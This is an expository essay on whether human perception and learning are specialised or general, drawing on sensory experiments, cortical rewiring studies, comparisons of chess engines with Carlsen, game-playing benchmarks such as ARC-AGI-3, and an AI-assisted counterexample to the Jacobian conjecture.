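Many tasks also require the observer to know how common each possibility is. If a blurred movement looks more like leftward than rightward motion, by 60 to 40, but rightward motion is three times as common, then "right" is the better answer, by 120 (40 × 3) to 60. If one kind of mistake is more harmful than another, the ideal observer also takes that into account.

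In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people combine sight and touch in this way. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, call the experiment a classic example of optimal combination. Four people judged the height of a virtual ridge about 55 millimetres high, which they saw in a three-dimensional display and felt through devices that pushed back against the finger and thumb. Using touch alone, they could reliably detect a height difference of about 8.5 per cent. Using sight alone, they could detect a difference of 4 per cent when the picture was clear and 20 per cent when the experimenters added the most visual noise.

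Ernst and Banks then let people see and feel each ridge at the same time, and secretly made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 millimetres. According to the formula, the weight on sight should have fallen from about 0.82 with the clear picture to 0.15 with the noisiest one. People's weights were close to the predictions. The noise changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted the weights within the one second they had with each ridge. They received no feedback, and none of them noticed that the heights differed.

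This result means that people made good use of the information their senses supplied, though a ruler would have measured the ridge far better. It is poor evidence of specialisation, because the weighting rule they used suits any two independent measurements of the same thing, and they applied it to an artificial ridge with artificial noise.

### Patterns that vary in natural images

A better test of whether vision fits its natural inputs is to compare many patterns, some that vary a lot in nature and some that hardly vary. Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues (2014), in *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing*, took 724 photographs of natural scenes, divided them into patches and turned every pixel black or white. They then examined each patch through a two-by-two-pixel window.

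The patches varied most in how often pixels matched the ones beside, above or below them. They varied less in how often diagonal neighbours matched, less still in how often the window contained an even number of black pixels, and least in how often three pixels in an L shape included an even number of black ones.

Hermundstad and colleagues then generated artificial textures that each contained only one of these patterns, or a chosen pair of them. Four people saw each display for 120 milliseconds and had to say in which of four places the texture differed from its background. Each person did this 47,520 times. Across all four kinds of pattern, the more a kind varied in the photographs, the more sensitive people were to it.

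The variation in the photographs matched people's sensitivity to single patterns with scores between 0.987 and 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match. Tests with reshuffled data showed that chance would very rarely produce so good a match, although any two lists of positive numbers tend to score fairly high on this scale. For example, the list 2, 2, 1, 1 scores 0.95 against 1, 1, 1, 1. The photographs also predicted how sensitivity to one pattern depended on another, with scores between 0.953 and 0.977. *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures* extends the prediction to textures with shades of grey.

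Hermundstad and colleagues propose that the brain puts the most effort into measuring features it cannot predict. That effort would be wasted on a feature that is nearly the same in every scene, but a feature that varies widely helps to distinguish one material or object from another.

People notice the three-pixel pattern less easily than the four-pixel one, even though counting the black pixels in a group of three is no more complicated than counting them in a group of four. We could not have predicted this from simplicity alone, and it is good evidence of a bias towards the structure of natural scenes. The results do not show whether the bias is inborn, because all four people had spent their lives looking at such scenes.

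The fit was also imperfect. In the photographs, the four-pixel pattern varied two to six times as much towards even counts as towards odd ones, but people's sensitivity to the two directions differed by a factor of no more than 1.2.

### Departures from the best possible

Rahnev and Denison collected many results in which people fall short of the ideal observer, and sorted them into eight classes. Some shortfalls disappear when researchers average over a group. In one experiment that Rahnev and Denison re-analysed, 17 people judged which way a pattern of stripes was tilted, in four sessions of 480 trials each. They showed a significant preference for one of the two answers in 57 of the 68 sessions. People also tend to repeat their previous answer, even when successive trials are unrelated. When they rate their confidence, they often use less information than they used for the decision itself,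 23 per cent less in one experiment.

People don't always combine their senses as well as Ernst and Banks found. In some experiments they trusted their eyes too much when locating something they could both see and hear, and in others they did no better with two cues than with one. Children don't combine cues optimally until they are about ten, which can be an advantage. In one experiment, adults merged two visual cues to the slant of a surface so thoroughly that they could no longer judge the cues separately. Children still could, so they did better when the cues disagreed. Rahnev and Denison suspect that researchers underreport failures to combine cues optimally, because they usually set out to demonstrate optimal combination.

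Most experiments offer only two answers, which may also make people look better than they are. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, ran four experiments with more options and concluded that most sensory information never reached the decision. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* reports that both autistic and non-autistic people departed further from the ideal when low contrast made viewing difficult.

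Falling short of optimal performance isn't always a sign of specialisation. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* distinguishes between following the wrong strategy and following the right one imprecisely. Any noisy system is imprecise, but a wrong strategy may be a sign of specialisation if it would have been right in ordinary life. For instance, people underestimate the speed of faint moving patterns, perhaps because they expect most things to be still or slow, as natural objects usually are. If so, their vision is specialised for the natural world and so is not optimal in the laboratory, though later experiments have challenged this explanation.

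The review drew 27 commentaries. The vision scientist Alan Stocker defended the assumption of optimality because it lets researchers make exact predictions before they run an experiment. Other commentators argued that apparent errors might help the brain store or process information efficiently. An observer who seems careless may also be saving time or energy that the experimenter did not account for.

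Rahnev and Denison reply that this makes the claim too easy to defend. For almost any behaviour, someone can find expectations and penalties for error that would make it optimal, so calling it optimal explains nothing until a separate experiment has confirmed those expectations and penalties. Their extreme example is an observer who shuts her eyes and guesses, yet still makes the best possible use of the information she has. They accept that human behaviour is generally sensible, and they read most of the commentators as claiming no more than that.

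Their objection is sound, and it limits the sense in which human perception can be called optimised. People come close to the optimum in particular tasks, given particular information and costs, and mostly under good conditions. No experiment supports the claim that perception as a whole is as good as it could be.

### Upside-down goggles and pictures made of touch

Experimenters have changed people's sensory inputs to test whether perception's close fit to natural inputs is permanent or lasts only as long as those inputs do. In 1897 the psychologist George Stratton published an account of spending eight days wearing a lens that turned his view upside down and swapped left and right. At first he reached in the wrong direction for everything. Within a few days he could walk around the house without much trouble.

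It is less clear that the world comes to look upright again. In a 1999 experiment by David Linden and his colleagues, four people wore inverting goggles for six to ten days. They regained their skills, but the world still looked upside down. People adapt much faster to a smaller change. When they look through prisms that shift the view sideways, they miss targets at first, then correct their aim after a few dozen attempts. When they take the prisms off, they miss in the opposite direction, so they must have recalibrated their movements and not merely reasoned about where to aim.

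Sensory substitution delivers information through a different sense than usual. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues connected a camera to 400 vibrating points in the back of a chair, which drew a crude picture on the sitter's skin. Blind people learned to recognise objects with it, provided they could move the camera themselves. Later devices turn pictures into sound, for example by using higher notes for points higher in the picture. Success with these devices shows that people can learn a new format for pictures, although the devices convey much less detail than the eye.

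Adults can learn to echolocate with tongue clicks, without any device. In 2021, Liam Norman, Lore Thaler and their colleagues described a ten-week training programme with 12 blind and 14 sighted people. Both groups improved substantially, including some of the oldest participants, who were in their seventies.

These skills are hard to explain if perception works only with the inputs it evolved for. But most of these changes kept neighbouring points in the picture next to each other. Inverting goggles do this even though they move every point to the opposite side, and so does drawing a picture on the skin. LeCun's imagined operation would not, because it would shuffle the fibres of the optic nerve.

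### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

In a more drastic change, surgeons redirected fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the thalamus that normally relays sounds to the auditory cortex. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur) reports that cells in the rewired auditory cortex then responded to lines at particular angles, and that cells with the same preferred angle lay together in patches, as they normally do in the visual cortex.

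von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, tested whether the animals could use these signals. They rewired only one side of the brain. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, the ferrets learned to go left when they saw a light on the normal side and right when they heard a sound. The experimenters then showed them a light that only the rewired side could detect. If it had seemed like a sound to the animals, they should have gone right, but they went left. When the experimenters destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets lost this ability and could still respond to sounds.

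The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that the auditory cortex is built from the start to process only sound. It is weaker evidence about LeCun's prediction, because the redirected fibres kept their rough order. Signals from neighbouring points in the scene still arrived close together, so the local wiring of the auditory cortex could process them much as the visual cortex would.

### New functions or existing capacities

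Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that the ferrets' auditory cortex did not become visual cortex. In their view, an area has reorganised only if it receives a new input and performs a computation it does not perform in normal animals, and that computation contributes to behaviour. The ferrets had a new input and new patches of angle-sensitive cells, but the task only required them to detect a light, and any sensory area can probably detect a signal. Von Melchner's ferrets could also tell some striped patterns apart, though less finely than normal animals, which suggests they could do somewhat more than detect light. Makin and Krakauer point out that the ferret researchers themselves had suggested that the primary sensory areas all perform similar operations. Nobody knows what would happen if the eye were connected to an area with a very different structure,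 such as the prefrontal cortex.

Makin and Krakauer's argument about blindness is stronger. They dispute the claim, often made by researchers, that the visual cortex of blind people takes on new tasks, such as reading Braille. They argue that some of these areas respond to touch or sound in sighted people too, only more weakly. An area can also keep dealing with the same kind of thing when the input comes through a different sense. After sighted people learned to read Braille by touch, reading it activated an area that normally responds to written words. In blind people, an area that normally responds to the sight of bodies responds to body shapes they feel or, after long training, perceive through a sensory substitution device.

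Experiments on deaf cats support this. Some deaf cats are better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of their view. This advantage disappeared when researchers temporarily switched off, by cooling, an auditory area that normally locates sounds. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on the cats' vision. Similarly, some children born with dense cataracts can see certain visual illusions immediately after surgery, even at the age of 12. If another sense had taken over their visual cortex, they should have needed to regain its use for vision first.

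Makin and Krakauer conclude that reorganisation in their sense "does not exist", even in infancy. This goes beyond the evidence. Whenever a brain area does something unexpected, one can say it had the capacity all along, which is hard to refute without an independent list of what each area can do. They come close to providing such a list for the areas that respond to bodies and words, where activity in sighted people supports their view. Their reply about the angle-sensitive patches in the ferrets is less convincing.

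If they are right, the consequences for human generality are mixed. An area that locates things or recognises bodies is specialised, and training cannot give it an unrelated job. But it may accept information from several senses, which makes the brain as a whole more adaptable than a label like "visual cortex" implies.

### Learning to see scrambled pictures

The most direct test of LeCun's prediction would be to rearrange the pixels of every picture in the same way and have people practise with the results. No such experiment seems to have been published. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) assumes, without testing people, that such shuffling prevents the human eye from detecting structure.

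Several experiments come close to testing whether long practice would restore normal recognition of scrambled pictures. In *Discriminating Scrambled Images with Covarying Domains and Seeds*, Searston, Tangen and colleagues (2022) set out to test what people can still detect in such pictures, and whether they can distinguish faces, birds and paintings after the pixels have been rearranged. The same group had found earlier that people can tell such categories apart at resolutions as low as two pixels by two, presumably from colour and brightness. Someone could therefore succeed with scrambled pictures without learning anything about where the pixels had gone.

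People can still recognise images after milder scrambling. Parikh (2011) notes in *Recognizing Jumbled Images* that people reliably recognise pictures whose parts have changed places, though each part is still intact. In McGill Vision Research's *Human visual performance for identifying letters affected by physiologically-inspired scrambling*, eight people identified letters scrambled in two ways, one imitating disorder in the visual cortex and the other disorder at an earlier stage. They did better with the second kind. Their mistakes resembled those of trained neural networks more than those of a program that compared each picture with a stored template.

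A fair test would need several precautions:

- **The same rearrangement throughout.** If every picture had its own random shuffle, there would be nothing to learn about the positions of the pixels.
- **New pictures at the end.** Otherwise people could memorise the training pictures one by one.
- **Matched colour and brightness.** Otherwise people could sort the pictures by their overall colour or brightness, which shuffling leaves unchanged.
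- **Brief displays.** With unlimited time, a person might work out the answer by deliberate reasoning, which would show something about intelligence but not about the visual cortex.
- **A great deal of practice.** A baby who is awake for ten hours a day sees for about 1,800 hours in its first six months. An adult who practised for an hour a day would need five years to match that.

Viewing a scrambled picture on a screen also differs from having a shuffled optic nerve, because whenever the eyes move, the picture slides across the retina and each pixel stimulates a different set of fibres. To imitate LeCun's operation, the display would have to use an eye tracker to shift the view with every eye movement and reapply the same shuffle relative to the eye. Ideally, the pictures would come from a camera on the person's head, so that the person could learn from the effects of moving, as Bach-y-Rita's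 volunteers did.

The researchers would also need to know how much a learner with no preference for neighbouring pixels can learn from a given number of examples. They could test this with a fully connected network, since the one in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* learned shuffled digits almost as well as normal ones. To separate the effect of shuffling from that of unfamiliarity, they could have a second group of people practise with upside-down pictures. If the people with shuffled pictures did much worse than both the network and the second group, they would have the learning bias that LeCun describes.

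Even if adults could not learn to see with scrambled vision, infants might, but it would be unethical to test this on babies. Researchers might instead raise animals with scrambled vision. Makin and Krakauer argue that the cortex can only strengthen connections and capacities it already has, which suggests that even young animals would have trouble. The angle-sensitive patches in the rewired ferrets give some reason to expect young animals to do better, since early visual input evidently shaped the wiring of an area that normally receives none.

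## Comparing people with machines

When a machine beats every person at a task, it shows that people perform below what is possible, which comparing people with each other could not show. The cause is harder to identify. People may lack speed, memory or practice, which would limit any learner, or their minds may be better suited to other tasks.

### Carlsen and the chess engines

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Even among people, his lead is now narrow. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) gives his December rating as 2804, his lowest since November 2010, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind. A 12-point rating lead predicts that the stronger player will score about 52 per cent of the points in a long match, while a 400-point lead predicts about 91 per cent.

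The best chess programs are far stronger than the best human players, but ratings are a poor measure of the gap. Pohl (2026), who runs matches between programs, rates Stockfish 19 at 3905. If that rating were comparable with human ratings, Carlsen would score about one point in 570 games. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes another list, which rated Stockfish at 3652 in April 2026. That rating would give him one point in about 130 games. Pohl rated a newer version of Stockfish, but that explains only about 30 points of the 253-point difference in rating. Pohl warns that because engines now play at a superhuman level, their ratings no longer correspond to human ratings at all.

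Thinking time gives a more meaningful comparison. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, would match the human champion with a thousandth of his time, or 0.18 seconds for every three minutes of his. It would still examine far more positions. On Pohl's computer, Stockfish 19 examines about 500,000 positions a second with a single core, or 90,000 in 0.18 seconds. A person who considered one position a second would get through 180 in three minutes.

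According to The Decoder, LeCun says people play chess worse than computers because they lack both the speed and the memory for "breadth-first tree exploration", which means considering every possible move, then every reply to each, and so on. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, two moves by each side lead to about 810,000 positions. He is right about speed, but engines like Stockfish don't need to store all those positions. They follow one line of play to its end, go back and try the next, and skip lines that cannot change the choice of move. Extra memory mainly saves them from repeating work.

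Machines can also play chess well without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a neural network on 15.3 billion move evaluations by Stockfish. The network judges each legal move without looking further ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues call its play grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because online ratings are well above those from face-to-face games and nobody has tested such networks in slow games.

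Adding a little search makes a large difference. Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. With 400 simulated lines of play per move, AlphaZero's rating rose from 1777 to 2470 and Leela's from 2292 to 2858. Stockfish, with 1.5 seconds per position, had time to examine several hundred thousand positions but rated just 77 points above Leela, so good judgement can evidently replace most of the search.

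The programs acquired that judgement through far more practice than a person could get. AlphaZero's networks learned from 44 million games. Someone who played ten games a day for 80 years would play about 292,000, so AlphaZero learned from about 150 lifetimes' worth of games. Speed, memory and practice could therefore explain the whole gap between Carlsen and the engines. Researchers could show that human learning is badly suited to chess only if a general-purpose program beat Carlsen while limited to about 300,000 training games and a few hundred positions per move.

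Some of the gap also comes from ideas that people had not yet discovered. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a method for extracting from AlphaZero chess concepts that do not appear in human games. Four top grandmasters studied examples of these concepts, and all four then did better on positions that required them. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people can learn at least some of what the machine found. People also get better at searching. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) reports that players of an unfamiliar board game planned further ahead as their skill improved.

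Hassabis accepted that Carlsen may not play optimally, given his finite memory and limited time, but was more impressed that people had invented chess. The invention of chess is a good reply to the claim that people adapt well only to tasks they evolved to address. It doesn't answer the point about Carlsen, because people can invent a game without playing it perfectly. It is also weak evidence about tasks that suit human minds badly, because generations of players changed the rules until they liked the game and would not have kept a game that bewildered everyone.

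Chess engines are still improving. Stockfish's developers report that version 19, from September 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than version 18, so perfect play must be further above Carlsen than the current engines are.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that chess is easy for computers and walking is hard. He attributed this to evolution. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort, but abstract reasoning is so recent that people still do it slowly and badly. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise argue that the skills people find most natural are the ones that mattered most for survival, and that these skills need not be simple.

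If Moravec was right, people have much inborn machinery for seeing and moving and very little for chess, which would make them specialised. But the evolutionary age of a skill has been a poor guide to when machines would acquire it. Recognising faces is far older than writing, yet software became good at recognising faces years before it could write a passable essay.

The supply of training material explains this order better. Engineers had millions of labelled photographs of faces, but nobody has recorded the nerve signals that people use to cross a rocky beach. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a similar explanation for recent progress in reasoning. It argues that current models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and a program can check their answers exactly. Chess and much of mathematics meet both conditions.

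In 2026 the paradox probably holds best for physical skills. LeCun was still using it in December 2025, when he said that robots could not do what any cat can. The paradox no longer holds for simple reasoning about objects, which even infants can do, because machines now match people on puzzles designed to test that reasoning.

### A video game without familiar objects

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on what they already know. They designed a game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and reaches a door. They then changed how the game looked but kept the layout and the shortest route to the door the same. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

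| Version | Average time in minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space as above, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
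| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average may therefore understate the difficulty.

Dubey and colleagues also tested a learning program that started with no knowledge of the world and received an internal reward for exploring. The full game was too hard for it, so they used a smaller one. When new textures hid what the objects were, the number of actions people needed rose from about 3,000 to 6,500. The program needed about 4 million actions either way. Hiding the objects or the empty space made no significant difference to it. But it took almost twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network, like people, responds in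 similar ways to things that look alike.

This is strong evidence that people have a learning bias, since the changes slowed them much more than they slowed the program. But the bias explains only part of the human advantage. Even with the unfamiliar textures, the program needed about 600 times as many actions as people did. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the bias is inborn, because the players were adults who had known ladders and keys for most of their lives. Dubey and colleagues note that the cues that mattered most, such as distinct objects, are the ones infants respond to earliest.

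In another game, the bias made people do worse than chance. The screen showed a robot and a princess, and the space that looked empty contained hidden rewards. All 30 players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Players who had known about the hidden rewards would presumably have looked for them, so the poor scores came from a wrong assumption rather than a lasting inability.

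### The ARC puzzles

The program in that experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The best source for a current comparison is the ARC series of puzzles, which Chollet began in 2019. In the early versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles.

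The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small games. Players know which controls they can use but have to work out the rules and the goal. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". They kept distinct objects, symmetry, gravity and characters that pursue goals. The games therefore lack the familiar meanings that Dubey and colleagues removed, but keep the more basic cues that players in that study needed most.

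ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, which *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* defines as at least two people finishing each game. The 458 participants were members of the public in San Francisco, who had one attempt at each game they played. Across the 25 games with published results, they finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All 10 players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest.

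In March 2026 the best AI models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At its highest effort setting, on 96 per cent of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level.

Astra's score depended heavily on what it could remember. At the highest setting, the same model scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 98.6 per cent when OpenAI's software also preserved its earlier reasoning. An observer who saw only the first result might have concluded that Astra was unsuited to many of the games, when it actually lacked memory, and human failures can be misread in the same way.

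The results show that machines can match people at learning simple new games. They cannot identify tasks that people are unable to learn, because people designed every game and revised or dropped any that proved too hard for human players. The 2011 comparison with Q-learning used random worlds instead. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

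Researchers could learn more about human specialisation by hiding the objects in these games, as Dubey and colleagues did, and testing both people and Astra. If people slowed down much more than Astra, the bias towards objects would be specific to people. If both slowed down equally, the result would be ambiguous, because any efficient learner might need such cues, or Astra might have picked up the human bias from its training data.

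### A counterexample that people had missed

Mathematics is a better place to look for human blind spots, because a proof can show that an answer is right even if nobody expected it. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about functions that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, F(x, y) = (x + y^2, y) turns (1, 2) into (5, 2). Subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes this.

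The Jacobian determinant measures how much a function stretches or shrinks the space around each point. If it has the same nonzero value everywhere, two points that are close enough together never produce the same result. The conjecture was that no two points would then produce the same result, however far apart they were, so another function of this kind could always undo the first. In *One Tiny Map*, Aragon describes 87 years of partial results, failed proofs and retractions.

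On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he had used the company's AI model Fable 5 to find this function of three numbers:

F(x, y, z) = (A, B, C), where

- A = (1 + xy)^3 z + y^2 (1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- B = y + 3x(1 + xy)^2 z + 3xy^2 (4 + 3xy)
- C = 2x − 3x^2 y − x^3 z

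Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), all give (−1/4, 0, 0). Readers can check this with school algebra. At the second point, for instance, C is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also confirmed the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

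The mathematician Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample. For a function of this size, the determinant could contain about 1,300 terms that vary from point to point. All of them have to vanish, but the three formulas have only 360 adjustable coefficients in total.

Tao also gave an explanation based on multiplying polynomials. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which bracket is the linear factor. A small change to the factors cannot turn one of these factorisations into another, so nearby pairs of factors have different products, but the three pairs here are far apart and have the same product. With suitable restrictions, pairs of linear and quadratic factors correspond exactly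 to the points of three-dimensional space, and multiplying the two factors in each pair gives the counterexample.

The case supports Goldfeder and colleagues insofar as it shows that people can overlook something simple for decades. It does not show that the counterexample was beyond human understanding. Once people had it, they could check it within minutes, and Tao published his explanation the next day, after using an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some calculations. People had lacked a way to find the counterexample, and many problems are much easier to check than to solve, for machines as well as people.

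Fable was not working alone, either. According to the announcement, another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had prompted the question, and Fable had learned from mathematics written by people. This is also a single case, and it became famous because people could recognise the answer.

The evidence for a blind spot would be better if a proof checker accepted a result that mathematicians still could not explain after years of trying. One step of the counterexample is slightly like this. Tao could verify with ordinary algebra that the pairs of factors match three-dimensional space exactly, but he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why they do.
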